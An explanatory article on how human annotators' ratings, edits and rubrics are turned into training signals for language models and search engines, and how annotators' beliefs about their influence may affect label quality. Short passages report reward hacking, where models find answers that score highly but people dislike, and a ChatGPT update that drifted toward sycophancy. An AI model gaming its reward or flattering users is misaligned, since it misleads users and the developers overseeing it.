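# Human feedback as training labels: how annotators' corrections are used and how beliefs about their influence affect label quality

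## Labels, corrections and the people who give them

In machine learning, human feedback consists of judgements that people record about data or an AI system's output, which a developer can use to train or test a model. Each judgement is a label, and the person who gives it is an annotator, whether a contractor on a piecework site, an employee or a doctor working by the hour. A correction is a label that revises the model's output, for instance by rewriting an answer or replacing a wrong category.

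Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, which developers train in stages. *Humans in the AI loop*, an explainer from the charity Privacy International, describes three. First, the model learns patterns of language from an enormous collection of unlabelled text. Second, in fine-tuning, the developer trains it on examples that annotators have labelled, so that it learns to tell right responses from wrong ones. Third, in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank the model's answers, and the developer trains it to give more answers like the highly ranked ones. Every stage adjusts the numbers inside the model until its output fits the data better. Retraining repeats this later with fresh data, so a correction someone makes today can change what a customer reads next month.

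### One wrong answer, six kinds of label

Suppose a shop's chatbot tells a customer that she can get a full refund on headphones up to 60 days after buying them, but the shop's policy allows only 30. An employee whose job includes checking the chatbot's replies sees the mistake. The review form on her screen determines what she records.

| Kind of label | What the reviewer records |
|---|---|
| Category label | She picks "wrong policy information" from a menu of error types. |
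| Rating | She gives the reply 2 out of 5. |
| Preference comparison | She reads two draft replies, one with the 60-day limit and one with the 30-day limit, and marks the second as better. |
| Edited answer | She changes "60 days" to "30 days" and leaves the rest alone. |
| Demonstration | She ignores the draft and writes the reply she would have sent. |
| Rubric | She lists criteria for any refund reply: correct time limit (5 points), asks for the purchase date (2 points), promises nothing outside the policy (3 points). |

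The survey *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (2025) groups human feedback by what the person does. Ratings and rankings are evaluative feedback, edits are corrective, and demonstrations and critiques are guidance. The survey also includes implicit feedback, which a system infers from people's behaviour. A customer who gives up on a chatbot and phones the shop would be an example.

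These kinds of feedback differ in how much information they contain. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), a rating gives one piece of behaviour a whole number from 1 to 10. A comparison records only which of two pieces is better, or that they are equal. A reviewer who prefers a 45-day reply to a 60-day reply therefore doesn't tell the developer that both are wrong. Comparisons are still widely used, on the assumption that people find it easier to compare two things than to score one.

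Developers may also convert labels into another form before training on them. They commonly train on rankings and keep ratings as supplementary information, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). But some turn ratings into pairs by matching the highest-scoring answer to a question with a randomly chosen lower-scoring one. A reply about a refund that the reviewer scored 4 out of 5, because it was correct but curt, can then become the worse answer in a training pair.

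An edit or a demonstration gives the developer the words the reviewer wanted, but takes her more time. A rubric applies more widely, because the developer can use it on refund replies that she will never see. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes rubrics and preference comparisons as the two dominant forms of supervision in fields where answers can't be checked automatically. Josh Dzieza's 2026 feature for The Verge, which the Chinese site ifeng ran in translation, explains the commercial demand for rubrics. A computer can test whether code runs, so a model can practise programming by trial and error. No comparable test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars in total to write down what makes work in their fields good. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) adds a technical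 reason for using rubrics, which is that a single score is hard to interpret and does not capture the several qualities that make a response good.

### Who gives the labels

Much of the paid work runs through outside companies. Anthropic states in the system card for its Claude Opus 4.8 model that it engages workers through data work platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (trying to make the model misbehave). The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that roughly 50,000 people vetted by outside vendors had access to the company's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. They generated around 133 million exchanges, an average of about 2,700 each.

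Pay varies widely. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 US data workers by a union and an advocacy group, found a median wage of $15 an hour among people who work for big technology firms through "complex webs of contractors". Professionals who teach and grade models in their own fields can earn much more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reported that recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys in October 2026. Mercor, a company that places such professionals, told Dzieza that about 30,000 of them work on its platform each week.

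bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 as labour middlemen between these professionals and developers such as OpenAI and Meta. Sometimes there is more than one layer. Remotasks, a site that gave labelling tasks to workers in Kenya, was a subsidiary of Scale AI, which in turn had OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft among its clients, and Privacy International notes that some of the Kenyan workers did not know of the connection. On one Mercor project in Dzieza's account, managers referred to the developer only as "the client". An annotator in this position sends labels to a company that passes them to another company, and whatever she knows about their use has to travel back by the same route.

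Other people, like the refund reviewer, label as a small part of another job. The closest published match to her case is *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which describes how Airbnb built labelling into live customer support. Forty agents answering US customers saw two AI-written replies for each case, in random order. They marked which was better and by how much, recorded whether they adopted a reply and why, scored the relevance of the help documents the system had retrieved, and flagged any it had missed. Each agent labelled about 11 cases a day alongside ordinary work, and the pilot collected labels from more than 5,000 cases. Airbnb fed the labels into its own retraining pipeline, and the time needed to update the models fell from three months to weeks. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues) describes a similar loop at the chip maker NVIDIA, around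 an in-house assistant that serves over 30,000 employees.

Ordinary users also supply labels, usually without thinking of it as work. OpenAI disclosed in May 2025 that a ChatGPT update had included an extra reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Anthropic (2026) says the training data for Claude Haiku 5.5 includes user data from feedback and bug reports, as well as data that users explicitly allowed to be used for training.

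### Three beliefs about one correction

The reviewer who changes "60 days" to "30 days" may believe that somebody will train the chatbot on her correction, or that it will stay in a log and never be used for training.

She may also think that her edit alone will fix the chatbot's next refund answer, or that it will have no noticeable effect among a hundred thousand others.

She means the correction to teach the shop's 30-day limit, but she might worry that the chatbot will learn something broader, such as a habit of quoting short deadlines or turning customers away.

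An annotator on a large platform may assume that the client trains on her work but not know whether a single label matters or what a model would learn from it. A question like "do you think your work affects the AI?" asks about all three at once, so the answers are hard to interpret.

Perceived influence is what an annotator believes a label will change in the model, and the three beliefs are its components. Actual influence is what the label does change, after the developer has filtered it, combined it with others, and decided whether to use it. Let D be the full set of training labels, including the reviewer's correction z, and let M(D) be the model that results from training on D. The actual influence of z is the difference between M(D) and M(D without z), for instance in how often each model gives the 30-day limit. The reviewer cannot see this difference, and measuring it directly means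 training the model twice, which is seldom worth doing for one label.

Agents can easily be wrong about whether their judgements reach a model, even in a pipeline as short as Airbnb's. Zhao and colleagues used a language model to filter out labelled examples that looked inconsistent or strayed from the instructions. It removed 14.3% of the examples meant for training the models that find and rank help documents, and 34.5% of those meant for the model that writes replies.

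Training on labels can also change a model in ways the annotators did not intend. When the Airbnb team trained on replies that agents had marked "better" or "significantly better", the model's helpfulness score rose from 0.694 to 0.766, but the overlap between the documents it cited and those a human would cite fell from 0.123 to 0.109. It seems unlikely that the agents were voting for worse citations. When the team kept only the preferred replies that agents had also adopted, citation overlap rose to 0.137 and helpfulness was 0.718. The agents' preferences were the same in both cases, but the developers' choice of filter changed what the model learned from them.

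In *HelpSteer3* (2025), a dataset of human feedback and edits, annotators revised model answers in line with written feedback from other people. Some made changes that they thought the answer needed but that the feedback had not asked for. *HelpSteer3* kept those edits as examples of unsatisfactory editing and paired them with good edits, so that a model could learn to tell the two apart. An annotator who made extra changes to improve an answer could therefore have supplied a negative example.

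The mismatch can add up across many users' clicks. A person who clicks thumbs-up on a pleasant reply is probably not asking for a more flattering chatbot. In its early assessment of the 2025 update, OpenAI said that several changes, including the thumbs signal, had each looked beneficial alone but may together have tipped ChatGPT towards sycophancy (flattery and undue agreement). It did not isolate how much the clicks contributed.

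### Two ways for a label to go wrong

Measuring label quality requires a standard. For the refund answer, the standard is the shop's policy. When the reviewer compares the tone of two replies, there is no policy to check against, so the sensible standard is the judgement she would sincerely give if she carefully considered only those two replies.

Labels can differ from the standard at random or in a common direction. A reviewer's rating can be written as y = t + b + e, where t is the rating the reply deserves, b is an error that all the reviewers share, and e is the reviewer's own error, which is as likely to be high as low. Suppose the reply deserves a 2 and individual errors are typically about one point. Across 100 independent reviewers, the individual errors mostly cancel, and the average is typically within about a tenth of a point of 2 + b. If every reviewer also adds half a point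 because they all think the chatbot is already too strict with customers, the average comes out near 2.5. Ten thousand reviewers would still average about 2.5, because collecting more labels reduces the random error but not the shared one.

Reviewers' beliefs about their influence could produce either random or shared error. A reviewer who thinks nobody will use her ratings may stop reading closely, which adds random error. One who thinks the chatbot will become harsher if she marks it down may rate it too generously, and if her colleagues reason the same way, they will share the same error. Carelessness can also cause shared error, since bored reviewers may all click the first option. Airbnb guards against this by showing the two replies in random order, so that the habit adds only random error.

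Inadequate training and too little time can also lead to bad labels, whatever annotators believe about their influence. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 87% of respondents said they regularly get tasks they are not adequately trained for, and more than half of those who work to a time estimate felt that it is often too short for accurate work.

The Airbnb pilot shows that the circumstances of labelling can matter a lot, but it is hard to tell which circumstance made the difference. Reviewers checked whether each label fitted what the agent had done. For the relevance of help documents, the agreement score was 0.436 when people labelled old records offline and 0.923 when agents labelled during live work. For preferences, it rose from 0.635 to 0.832. Agents on live cases may have believed more strongly that their labels would be used. They also had a better tool and a real customer's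 problem fresh in mind, which seem sufficient to explain the gain. The score also can't detect a bias that affects both labels and actions. If forty agents all leaned the same way in their labels and in their replies to customers, their agreement score would still be perfect.

The developer sees the refund reviewer's label but not what she expected training to do with it. Another reviewer with the same opinion of the chatbot's answer but different expectations might have given a different label. If labels depend on these expectations, the developer can't tell whether the model has learned from her judgement of the answer or her guess about the training. To find out, researchers need to keep the answer the same while changing what people believe about how their labels will be used.

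## How ratings and corrections change a model

A developer can use the refund reviewer's correction in several ways, and each gives it a different amount of influence over the chatbot. Most current methods descend from the one OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into a group of models called InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes its three steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote answers to prompts (the requests people type into a model), and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score. Finally, the language model answered another set of prompts, and OpenAI trained it to give high-scoring answers more often.

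The three sets held about 13,000, 33,000 and 31,000 prompts. The last set had no human labels, so the contractors influenced that step only through the reward model's predictions of what they would like. After training, contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time.

### From the reviewer's screen to a new model

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes in unusual detail how a large developer repeats this process. Suppose the refund reviewer had worked on Llama 3.

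For each prompt, Meta drew one answer from each of two versions of its model. The reviewer might see a 60-day reply from one version and a 30-day reply from the other. She would mark the better reply and say whether it was significantly, clearly, slightly or marginally better. She could then edit that reply, or tell the model what to fix and let it rewrite the reply.

Meta next removed the close calls. It trained only on comparisons that annotators had rated in the top two of the four levels, so if she had hesitated over the tone and clicked "slightly better", Meta would have discarded her comparison. Close calls become more common as models improve. Meta had collected over a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches for its previous model, and *Llama 2* (2023) reports that the share with no clear winner rose dramatically over that time. For Llama 3, Meta made the prompts more complex after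 each round, which probably kept some differences between responses visible.

Developers also select the annotators. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out that OpenAI screened InstructGPT's contractors partly by their agreement with its own researchers, with 75% as a soft cut-off. When several people label the same item, developers also have to combine their answers. *HelpSteer3* assigned three to five annotators to each task and kept the three who agreed most about how helpful the answer was, because early checks suggested that outliers tended to be mistaken. That rule seems reasonable on average, but if four reviewers call a refund reply perfectly helpful and a fifth notices that it gives the wrong time limit, the fifth reviewer's rating is discarded.

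In each of six rounds, Meta trained a reward model on the surviving comparisons, used it to choose answers for the language model to imitate, and then trained the language model directly on comparisons. It also averaged the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) of models from several experimental runs. After testing, the new models produced answers for the next round of labelling. Meta trained the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far, but used only the latest batches to train the language model directly. A label from the first round could therefore still affect the sixth, but only through the reward model.

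### Imitating an answer

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce an answer that someone has written, corrected or selected. A language model generates text by assigning probabilities to possible next tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Fine-tuning raises the probability of each token in the target answer by minimising the loss, which is the sum of −ln(p) over those tokens, where p is the probability the model gives each one.

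Suppose the reviewer's edited reply reads "You can return them within 30 days", and the chatbot gives "30" a probability of only 0.05. That token adds 3.0 to the loss, but would add only 0.1 if training raised its probability to 0.9. The chatbot probably generated most of the other words itself and already gives them high probabilities, so they add little. Her small edit can therefore account for much of what the chatbot learns from the reply.

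A model can learn to imitate answers that no person wrote. When training Llama 3, Meta usually sampled between 10 and 30 answers from its latest model for each prompt from its annotation work, then used the reward model to pick the best one for imitation. Most of Llama 3's training data at this stage came from models. Reviewers who only compared answers could still affect what the next model imitated, because their comparisons helped train the reward model used to pick those answers.

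### Turning votes into scores

To learn from comparisons, a reward model needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

rA and rB are the scores of the two answers. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) describes them as values of a hidden "true reward" that represents people's preferences. Equal scores give a probability of one half. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it.

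The formula can also be used to estimate the score gap from the votes. If A is the 30-day reply and wins 70 of 100 votes, the estimated gap is ln(70/30), or about 0.85. How much one more vote for A changes this estimate depends on how many votes there were before.

| Votes for A and B | Score gap | Change from one more vote for A |
|---|---|---|
| 7 and 3 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| 70 and 30 | 0.85 | 0.014 |
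| 7,000 and 3,000 | 0.85 | 0.00014 |

A reviewer is right to think that her vote will barely affect the score when ten thousand others have voted on the same two replies. How a given score gap affects the chatbot's behavior is a separate question, because training doesn't simply reproduce the vote percentages in how often the chatbot gives each reply.

In InstructGPT's last step, training maximised the reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

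r − β ln(π/π₀)

π is the probability that the new model gives an answer, π₀ is the probability that the starting model gives it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) uses the exact solution to this problem. Training to that solution multiplies the starting model's odds of A against B by exp((rA − rB)/β).

Meta used β = 0.1 when it trained Llama 3 on comparisons. At that value, a gap of 0.85 multiplies the odds of the 30-day reply by (70/30)¹⁰, or about 4,800. If the chatbot used to give the 60-day reply 99 times for every 30-day reply, it would now choose the 30-day reply about 98% of the time, even though only 70% of reviewers preferred it. Real training may stop well short of the exact solution, and developers scale their rewards differently, so these figures illustrate the mechanism rather than predict any particular model's behavior.

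By the same arithmetic, a small bias that many reviewers share affects the model much more than one person's vote. Suppose two replies are equally good and the chatbot gives them equally often, but a common misunderstanding makes the vote 55 to 45. With β = 0.1, the exact solution gives the favoured reply 88% of the time. One extra vote for a reply raises its odds by about 15% when the vote is 70 to 30, but by only about 0.14% when it is 7,000 to 3,000.

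### How one label reaches other answers

Developers usually collect one judgement, or a handful, on each of many thousands of pairs of replies, and the reward model must also score replies that nobody has compared. It uses the same weights to score every reply, so adjusting them to fit one comparison changes other scores too.

In a toy reward model, a reply earns w₁ points for giving the correct time limit and w₂ points for being short, with both weights starting at zero. The reviewer prefers a short, correct reply to a long, wrong one. The model gave her choice a probability of one half, so a training step with a learning rate of 0.1 adds 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.05 to each weight. Every short reply now scores 0.05 higher, including replies about delivery charges that she has never seen. She may not have cared about length, but this comparison alone can't separate the effect of length from that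 of correctness. If she then prefers a long, correct reply to a short, wrong one, the next step raises w₁ to 0.10 and returns w₂ to zero.

The factor (1 − 0.5) is 1 minus the probability that the reward model already gave to the annotator's choice, so a label that the model predicted with 99% confidence changes it one-fiftieth as much as a label to which it gave a 50% probability. An annotator's influence is therefore likely to be greatest on unusual cases that few other labels cover, and a careless label also does more damage there.

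Ouyang and colleagues tested whether what a reward model learns from some people carries over to others. They divided their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on the labels from four, and used them to predict the choices of the fifth. The models were right 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for contractors whose labels they had trained on. There was little room to do better, since contractors agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time. The experiment shows that what a model learns from a group's labels generalises to other people, though it can't isolate the effect of a single label.

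Developers can also use labels to train models that did not exist when the labels were given. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) released over 40,000 human comparisons under a licence that lets anyone reuse them. Reward models trained on the comparisons scored 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, two tests of reward models, about ten points above the best earlier results. NVIDIA then trained a generative reward model for its Nemotron models on these comparisons, part of a public collection of votes from a chatbot-comparison site, and some synthetic safety data (*Nemotron 3 Nano*, 2025). This reward model writes an analysis of the strengths and weaknesses of two answers before it scores them.

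During that training, the generative reward model's reward fell by one for each point of difference between its scores and the recorded ones. If annotators had given two refund replies a 2 and a 5 for helpfulness and a 6 for the ranking, and the model predicted 3, 5 and 5, its reward was −2. Once trained, it compared answers during the main model's training, where each step covered 128 prompts with 16 answers apiece. Comparing every pair would have taken 120 comparisons per prompt, so NVIDIA arranged the answers in a ring and compared only neighbours, which took 16. The reward model still made more than 2,000 comparisons per step, and in 20 steps it would make about as many as the human annotators had made for the whole dataset. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports reusing the same training set for another model.

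Because the reward model generalises, a model in training may also find answers that score highly but that people would dislike, a problem known as reward hacking. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that larger and more capable models increasingly tend to do this, particularly when the reward model is smaller or weaker. NVIDIA responded by building a bigger reward model.

### Training directly on pairs

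Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the separate reward model. The method takes the exact solution above and runs it in reverse, so that the change in the language model's own probabilities serves as the score. For a preferred answer A and a rejected answer B, the loss is:

−ln σ(β[ln(π(A)/π₀(A)) − ln(π(B)/π₀(B))])

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) is the Bradley–Terry curve again. At the start of training, neither reply's probability has changed, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of the 30-day reply and halves that of the 60-day reply. With β = 0.1, the loss falls only to 0.63, so training continues to widen the gap between the two probabilities.

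A single comparison, with one vote for A and none for B, is a unanimous result that no finite score gap fits exactly, so training on it alone would have no natural stopping point. In practice, developers train for a limited number of steps, and other pairs affect the same weights. The vote arithmetic for repeated comparisons is therefore a poor guide to the effect of a single one, which depends on how long training lasts and which other examples resemble it.

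Meta found that DPO needed less computing power than the older reinforcement learning method for its large models and performed better, especially at following instructions. But some models repeated themselves at the end of an answer or stopped abruptly. Meta suspected that this happened because both answers in a pair contain the same markers for the start and end of a message, so the loss was pushing the probability of those markers up and down at once. It therefore left the markers out of the loss. The annotators had presumably been judging the content of the answers, and their labels were not wrong.

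With direct preference optimization (DPO), a label still affects the model's answers to other prompts, because the language model also uses the same weights for all of them. But DPO does not give the developer a separate reward model for scoring new answers. Llama 3's training used both DPO and a reward model.

### What happens to edits and written comments

When a Llama 3 annotator edited the better answer, Meta ranked the edited answer first, the chosen one second, and the rejected one third. If the refund reviewer chooses a 45-day reply over a 60-day reply and then changes "45" to "30", the ranking shows that the 45-day reply was also wrong. The edited and chosen replies differ only in that number, so the reward model is less likely to learn a preference for length or tone instead.

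*HelpSteer3* recruited more than 7,000 annotators from over 80 countries through two outside companies. Some wrote comments of 50 to 250 words on how helpful an answer was, and separate groups edited the answers to follow those comments. After cleaning, the data contained 81,642 answers with comments and 14,461 with edits.

NVIDIA trained one model to write such comments and another to carry out the edits. After the chatbot drafted an answer, the feedback model commented on it and the edit model revised it before the user saw it. Human edits could thus improve the answers users read without changing the chatbot's weights.

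The team hadn't recorded which comments each editor used, so it used a language model to compare the comments with the editor's summary of the changes. It then removed any comment that the summary didn't cover. If an editor fixed a problem but forgot to mention it in the summary, a colleague's comment about that problem could be removed from the example.

After training only to imitate human edits, the edit model returned the original answer unchanged about 30% of the time, even when the comments described clear faults. The researchers thought this might be because human editors keep most of the original text, so copying everything gets most of the tokens right. They then trained a reward model on 3,274 items that paired good edits with bad or missing ones, and used it to train the edit model, which then stopped returning answers unchanged.

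On Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, feedback and editing raised one 70-billion-parameter model's score from 85.0 to 87.0, each with a margin of error of about 1.5 points. A weaker starting model gained much more, rising from 62.4 to 74.8. With eight drafts per prompt, more comments and a better way of selecting the final answer, the first system reached 92.7, above OpenAI's o1-preview at the time. Human judges saw a more modest improvement, preferring the full system's answer on 16 of 44 usable prompts and the plain model's on 7, and rating the other 21 about the same.

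The edits also influenced other models, which NVIDIA fine-tuned on answers from the full system. One of these, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, rose from 18.3 to 55.5 on the same benchmark, although the people who wrote comments or edits had not needed to see any of its answers.

### Scoring answers against a rubric

Developers can also turn an expert's rubric into a reward. *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026), a paper on automatic essay marking, gives the usual formula:

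reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all the weights)

The refund rubric gave 5 points for stating the time limit, 2 for asking for the purchase date and 3 for including nothing outside the policy. A reply that gives the 30-day limit but doesn't ask for the purchase date earns 8 of 10 points, or 0.8. A reply that offers 60 days and asks for the date earns only 0.2, because the longer limit fails both the first and third criteria.

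One decision by the rubric's writer can affect every answer scored with it. If she doubles the weight on the time limit, the rewards become 0.87 and 0.13. If she mistypes the limit as 60 days, training will reward the wrong answer each time the question comes up. A slip like this in a rubric acts like an error that all the reviewers share, whereas in a set of comparisons it would be one noisy label among many.

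A judge, usually another language model, must also decide whether each criterion is met. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that rubric rewards extend training to open-ended tasks but depend strongly on the quality of this judge. An expert may write "promises nothing outside the policy" with one meaning in mind, and the judge may apply it thousands of times with another.

*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) reports encouraging results with expert rubrics. Researchers trained GLM 4.6, a Chinese open-weight model, on customer-support tasks from the CoreCraft collection. After one pass through the training data, the model scored 11.4 percentage points higher on unseen CoreCraft tasks than before training, and 7.4 points higher on a separate test of retail customer service. These gains show that the whole procedure helped, but not how much the experts' wording contributed compared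 with practising the tasks.

Human comparisons can also be used to train models that write grading rubrics. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), the model wrote a separate rubric for each research question. Part of its reward depended on whether the rubric ranked a report people had preferred above one they had rejected. The rubrics then provided rewards for a report-writing model, so people's choices between reports influenced the criteria used to score reports on other questions.

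### How much training still depends on human labels

Developers generally have a computer check answers when it can. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, advises making a task checkable if at all possible, because a program gives the same score every time and costs almost nothing to run. The guide reserves learned reward models for qualities such as open-ended helpfulness.

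*Nemotron 3 Nano* describes automatically scored training on roughly 350,000 tasks, including 121,000 in mathematics, 22,000 in programming and 135,000 multiple-choice questions. The model's initial fine-tuning used more than 18 million samples, many of them written by other models. The 40,000 human comparisons were far fewer, but their number is a poor guide to their influence, because they helped determine how the model behaves in ordinary conversation, where automatic checks are least useful.

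Recent models often learn from several specialist models. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, NVIDIA trained more than ten "teacher" models and then trained the final model to match their token probabilities. The software teacher got its reward from hidden tests of its code, while the chat teacher was trained repeatedly against a generative reward model. A judgement used to train that reward model would affect the final model only through the chat teacher. The newer *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) combines automatic checks and human-feedback training in its main reinforcement learning stage and sends each answer to the scorer that suits the task.

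Some developers report needing fewer human judgements for open-ended tasks. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) says its team replaced conventional reward models, which need extensive human annotation, with rubric-guided data and trained the language model to act as its own generative reward model, using only a minimal set of human annotations.

The change in the GLM models is less complete. For *GLM-4.5* (2025), annotators compared answers for instruction-following, safety and factual accuracy, and the developer trained a reward model on their choices alongside AI feedback and fixed rules. *GLM-5* (2026) still combines rules with two types of reward model, but it adds answers written by human experts as examples of style. Its developers had found that training only on model-written answers tended to produce verbose, formulaic prose. They also worked with annotation companies to build mathematics and science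 questions, a role in which people influence what a model practises but may never rate its answers.

AI systems can also supply preference labels. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), researchers used a very small language model to label comparisons for a larger one. On a standard dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, the larger model reached 65.9% on the study's accuracy measure with the small model's labels and 64.4% with human labels. Keeping only the 30% of labels in which the small model was most confident raised the result to 67.7%. The differences are modest and both models are far smaller than current chatbots, but the experiment suggests that consistent machine labels can be about as useful as noisy human ones for familiar kinds of comparisons.

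Written criticism is expensive to collect, so researchers have looked for ways to get more from a small amount. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) rewards a generative reward model for making the same main criticisms as a person did, and trains another model to predict that reward for examples without human criticism. This worked about as well as having human criticism for every example. *EnGRICH* (2026) also found that a limited number of human critiques improved both a reward model's choices and the quality of its reasons.

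If developers need fewer human labels, each label may affect the model more because it makes up a larger share of the total. A reward model trained on a small set of labels can also score an enormous number of answers. An annotator on such a project could therefore do less work than her predecessors and have a larger effect on the model, provided that the developer uses her labels for training.

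## Where human judgements go when they do not train the model

Developers collect many judgements that never enter a training set. Some are evaluation-only labels, which developers use only to measure a system. Suppose the headphone shop wants to know whether a newer chatbot is better than its current one. Its staff compare 300 pairs of replies, one from each version, and prefer the new version in 165. The shop switches to the new version without training either chatbot on the votes. The refund reviewer's vote counts slightly towards this choice but does not change what either chatbot has learned. Removing one vote for the new version would lower its share from 55% to 54.8%.

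Her correction of the 60-day reply could also become a gold question, an item with a known answer that a company mixes into the work to check annotators. A new colleague who approves the 60-day reply would fail the check. OpenAI similarly used researchers' labels to screen contractors for InstructGPT, so those labels helped determine who would teach the model.

Or the shop may just send the corrected reply to the customer. She gets the right answer within minutes, but the chatbot still offers the next customer 60 days. The reviewer could have used the same edit box and button in every case.

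### Google's search raters

About 16,000 people, employed by outside suppliers, rate Google's search results, according to Google's *Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (2023). Together they speak more than 80 languages. For a typical test, Google samples a few hundred searches and shows raters two sets of results, one with a proposed change to the search engine and one without. The raters say which they prefer and why. In other tasks, they score how well a web page achieves its purpose or how well a result meets the searcher's needs.

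Google's *Improving Search with rigorous testing* reports that in 2023 the company ran 719,326 search quality tests and 124,942 side-by-side experiments, and launched 4,781 changes. That is about 26 side-by-side experiments for every launch, which means many raters must have been voting in repeat tests or on changes that Google never launched. A vote against a bad change is useful, but the rater won't see its effect in the search engine.

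Google's *General Guidelines* (2025), the manual for its raters, states that ratings do not directly affect ranking. It explains that no single rating can move a page up or down, since people could never rate every page on the web. It adds that ratings also help improve search engines by providing examples of helpful and unhelpful results, which sounds a lot like training.

Evidence from the US government's antitrust case against Google shows that the company uses raters' judgements to train or tune parts of its search engine. In its ruling on remedies, the US District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) described two ranking models, RankEmbed and its successor RankEmbedBERT. Both rely on search logs and on the scores that raters give when Google measures the quality of its results. In *Rebuttal Testimony of Professor Douglas W. Oard* (2023), an expert witness for the plaintiffs adapted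 a table from the other side's evidence to list six parts of the search engine that Google had trained or tuned with rating data. Interview notes that the US Department of Justice released describe a simpler method, in which Google fits a formula for most ranking signals to data that include raters' labels.

On 11 September 2025, nine days after the ruling, the Guardian published an article about people who rate Google's AI products. Casilli (2025) reprinted it in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*. Google told the newspaper that the ratings help it measure its systems but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". The rater manual that mentions helpful and unhelpful examples has the same date as the article.

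The court evidence concerns search ranking, so it does not show that Google trains its Gemini models on raters' scores. For search, the word "directly" matters because one rating cannot change a page's position, but a model trained on many ratings can affect pages that no rater has seen. Google's practice may also have changed. According to the search consultant Haynes, Google's search liaison, Danny Sullivan, tweeted "We don't use it that way" in 2018 in response to a question about using rater data for machine learning. The tweet is no longer online.

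When a developer uses the same kind of ratings for training and testing, it can miss errors that the raters share. According to internal Google documents that Oard quoted, raters may not understand technical searches and sometimes undervalue recent pages when the searcher wants fresh information. A model that learned to undervalue recent pages from raters would not be penalised for it in a test scored by similar raters. Oard also argued in court that Google's quality score, which combines raters' marks for the top five results, exaggerates Google's lead over Bing because Google trains on the score and Bing does not. His reasoning seems sound, though he was a witness against Google.

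People who use the search engine can affect its results faster than the people paid to judge them. A 2021 Google document in the same testimony describes Instant Glue, a system that gathers clicks and other behaviour from the past 24 hours with a delay of about ten minutes. On the day of an attack in the French city of Nice, people who searched for "nice pictures" mainly wanted news and pictures from the city, and Instant Glue would suppress the usual block of images. People who clicked on news stories that day probably didn't know they were helping to change the results page for others.

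### Labels that developers drop, store or use to train a rater

Developers discard some labels before using them for training or measurement, as Airbnb and Meta did with the labels they filtered out. An annotator is unlikely to notice, because she has finished the task by the time the developer drops her label.

Developers may also store feedback that they decide not to use. According to the court, Google considered training its base Gemini models on records of searches and clicks but concluded that the benefit was not worth the cost. RankEmbed needs only a hundredth of the data used for earlier ranking models and gives better results. In testimony quoted by Oard, Pandu Nayak, Google's vice-president of search, explained that extra data helps less and less while the cost of processing it rises, so at some point the company stops adding more. The refund reviewer may therefore be right that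 the shop's last chatbot learned from her corrections but wrong to expect that the next one will.

A developer can also train a second model to do the rating. If the reviewer grades 2,000 replies, the shop could train an automatic rater to imitate her, test it on another 200, and then have it check every reply overnight. Her judgements would train the rater but not the chatbot she was grading, and the shop might then need her less. Some raters at GlobalLogic, a contractor that supplies people to grade Google's AI products, fear being replaced in this way. Business Standard, summarising an investigation by Wired, reported that internal documents suggest GlobalLogic is training a Google AI system that could replace their work.

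### Human review in Amazon's Just Walk Out shops

Amazon's Just Walk Out technology uses cameras and sensors to detect what each customer takes, and the customer gets a receipt after leaving. In April 2024 Amazon said it would remove the technology from 28 Amazon Fresh and two Whole Foods stores in the US, though Del Rey (2024) noted in Fortune that the company was not abandoning it. The announcement drew attention to the people who helped run it.

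*Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of a report by The Information, describes how more than 1,000 remote employees labelled training video and reviewed cases where Amazon's cashier-free system had failed. In mid-2022 the system needed about 700 human reviews per 1,000 sales, against a target of 20 to 50. McGraw Hill (2024), in a teaching note based on press coverage, adds that customers often waited hours for receipts while offshore staff reviewed the recordings.

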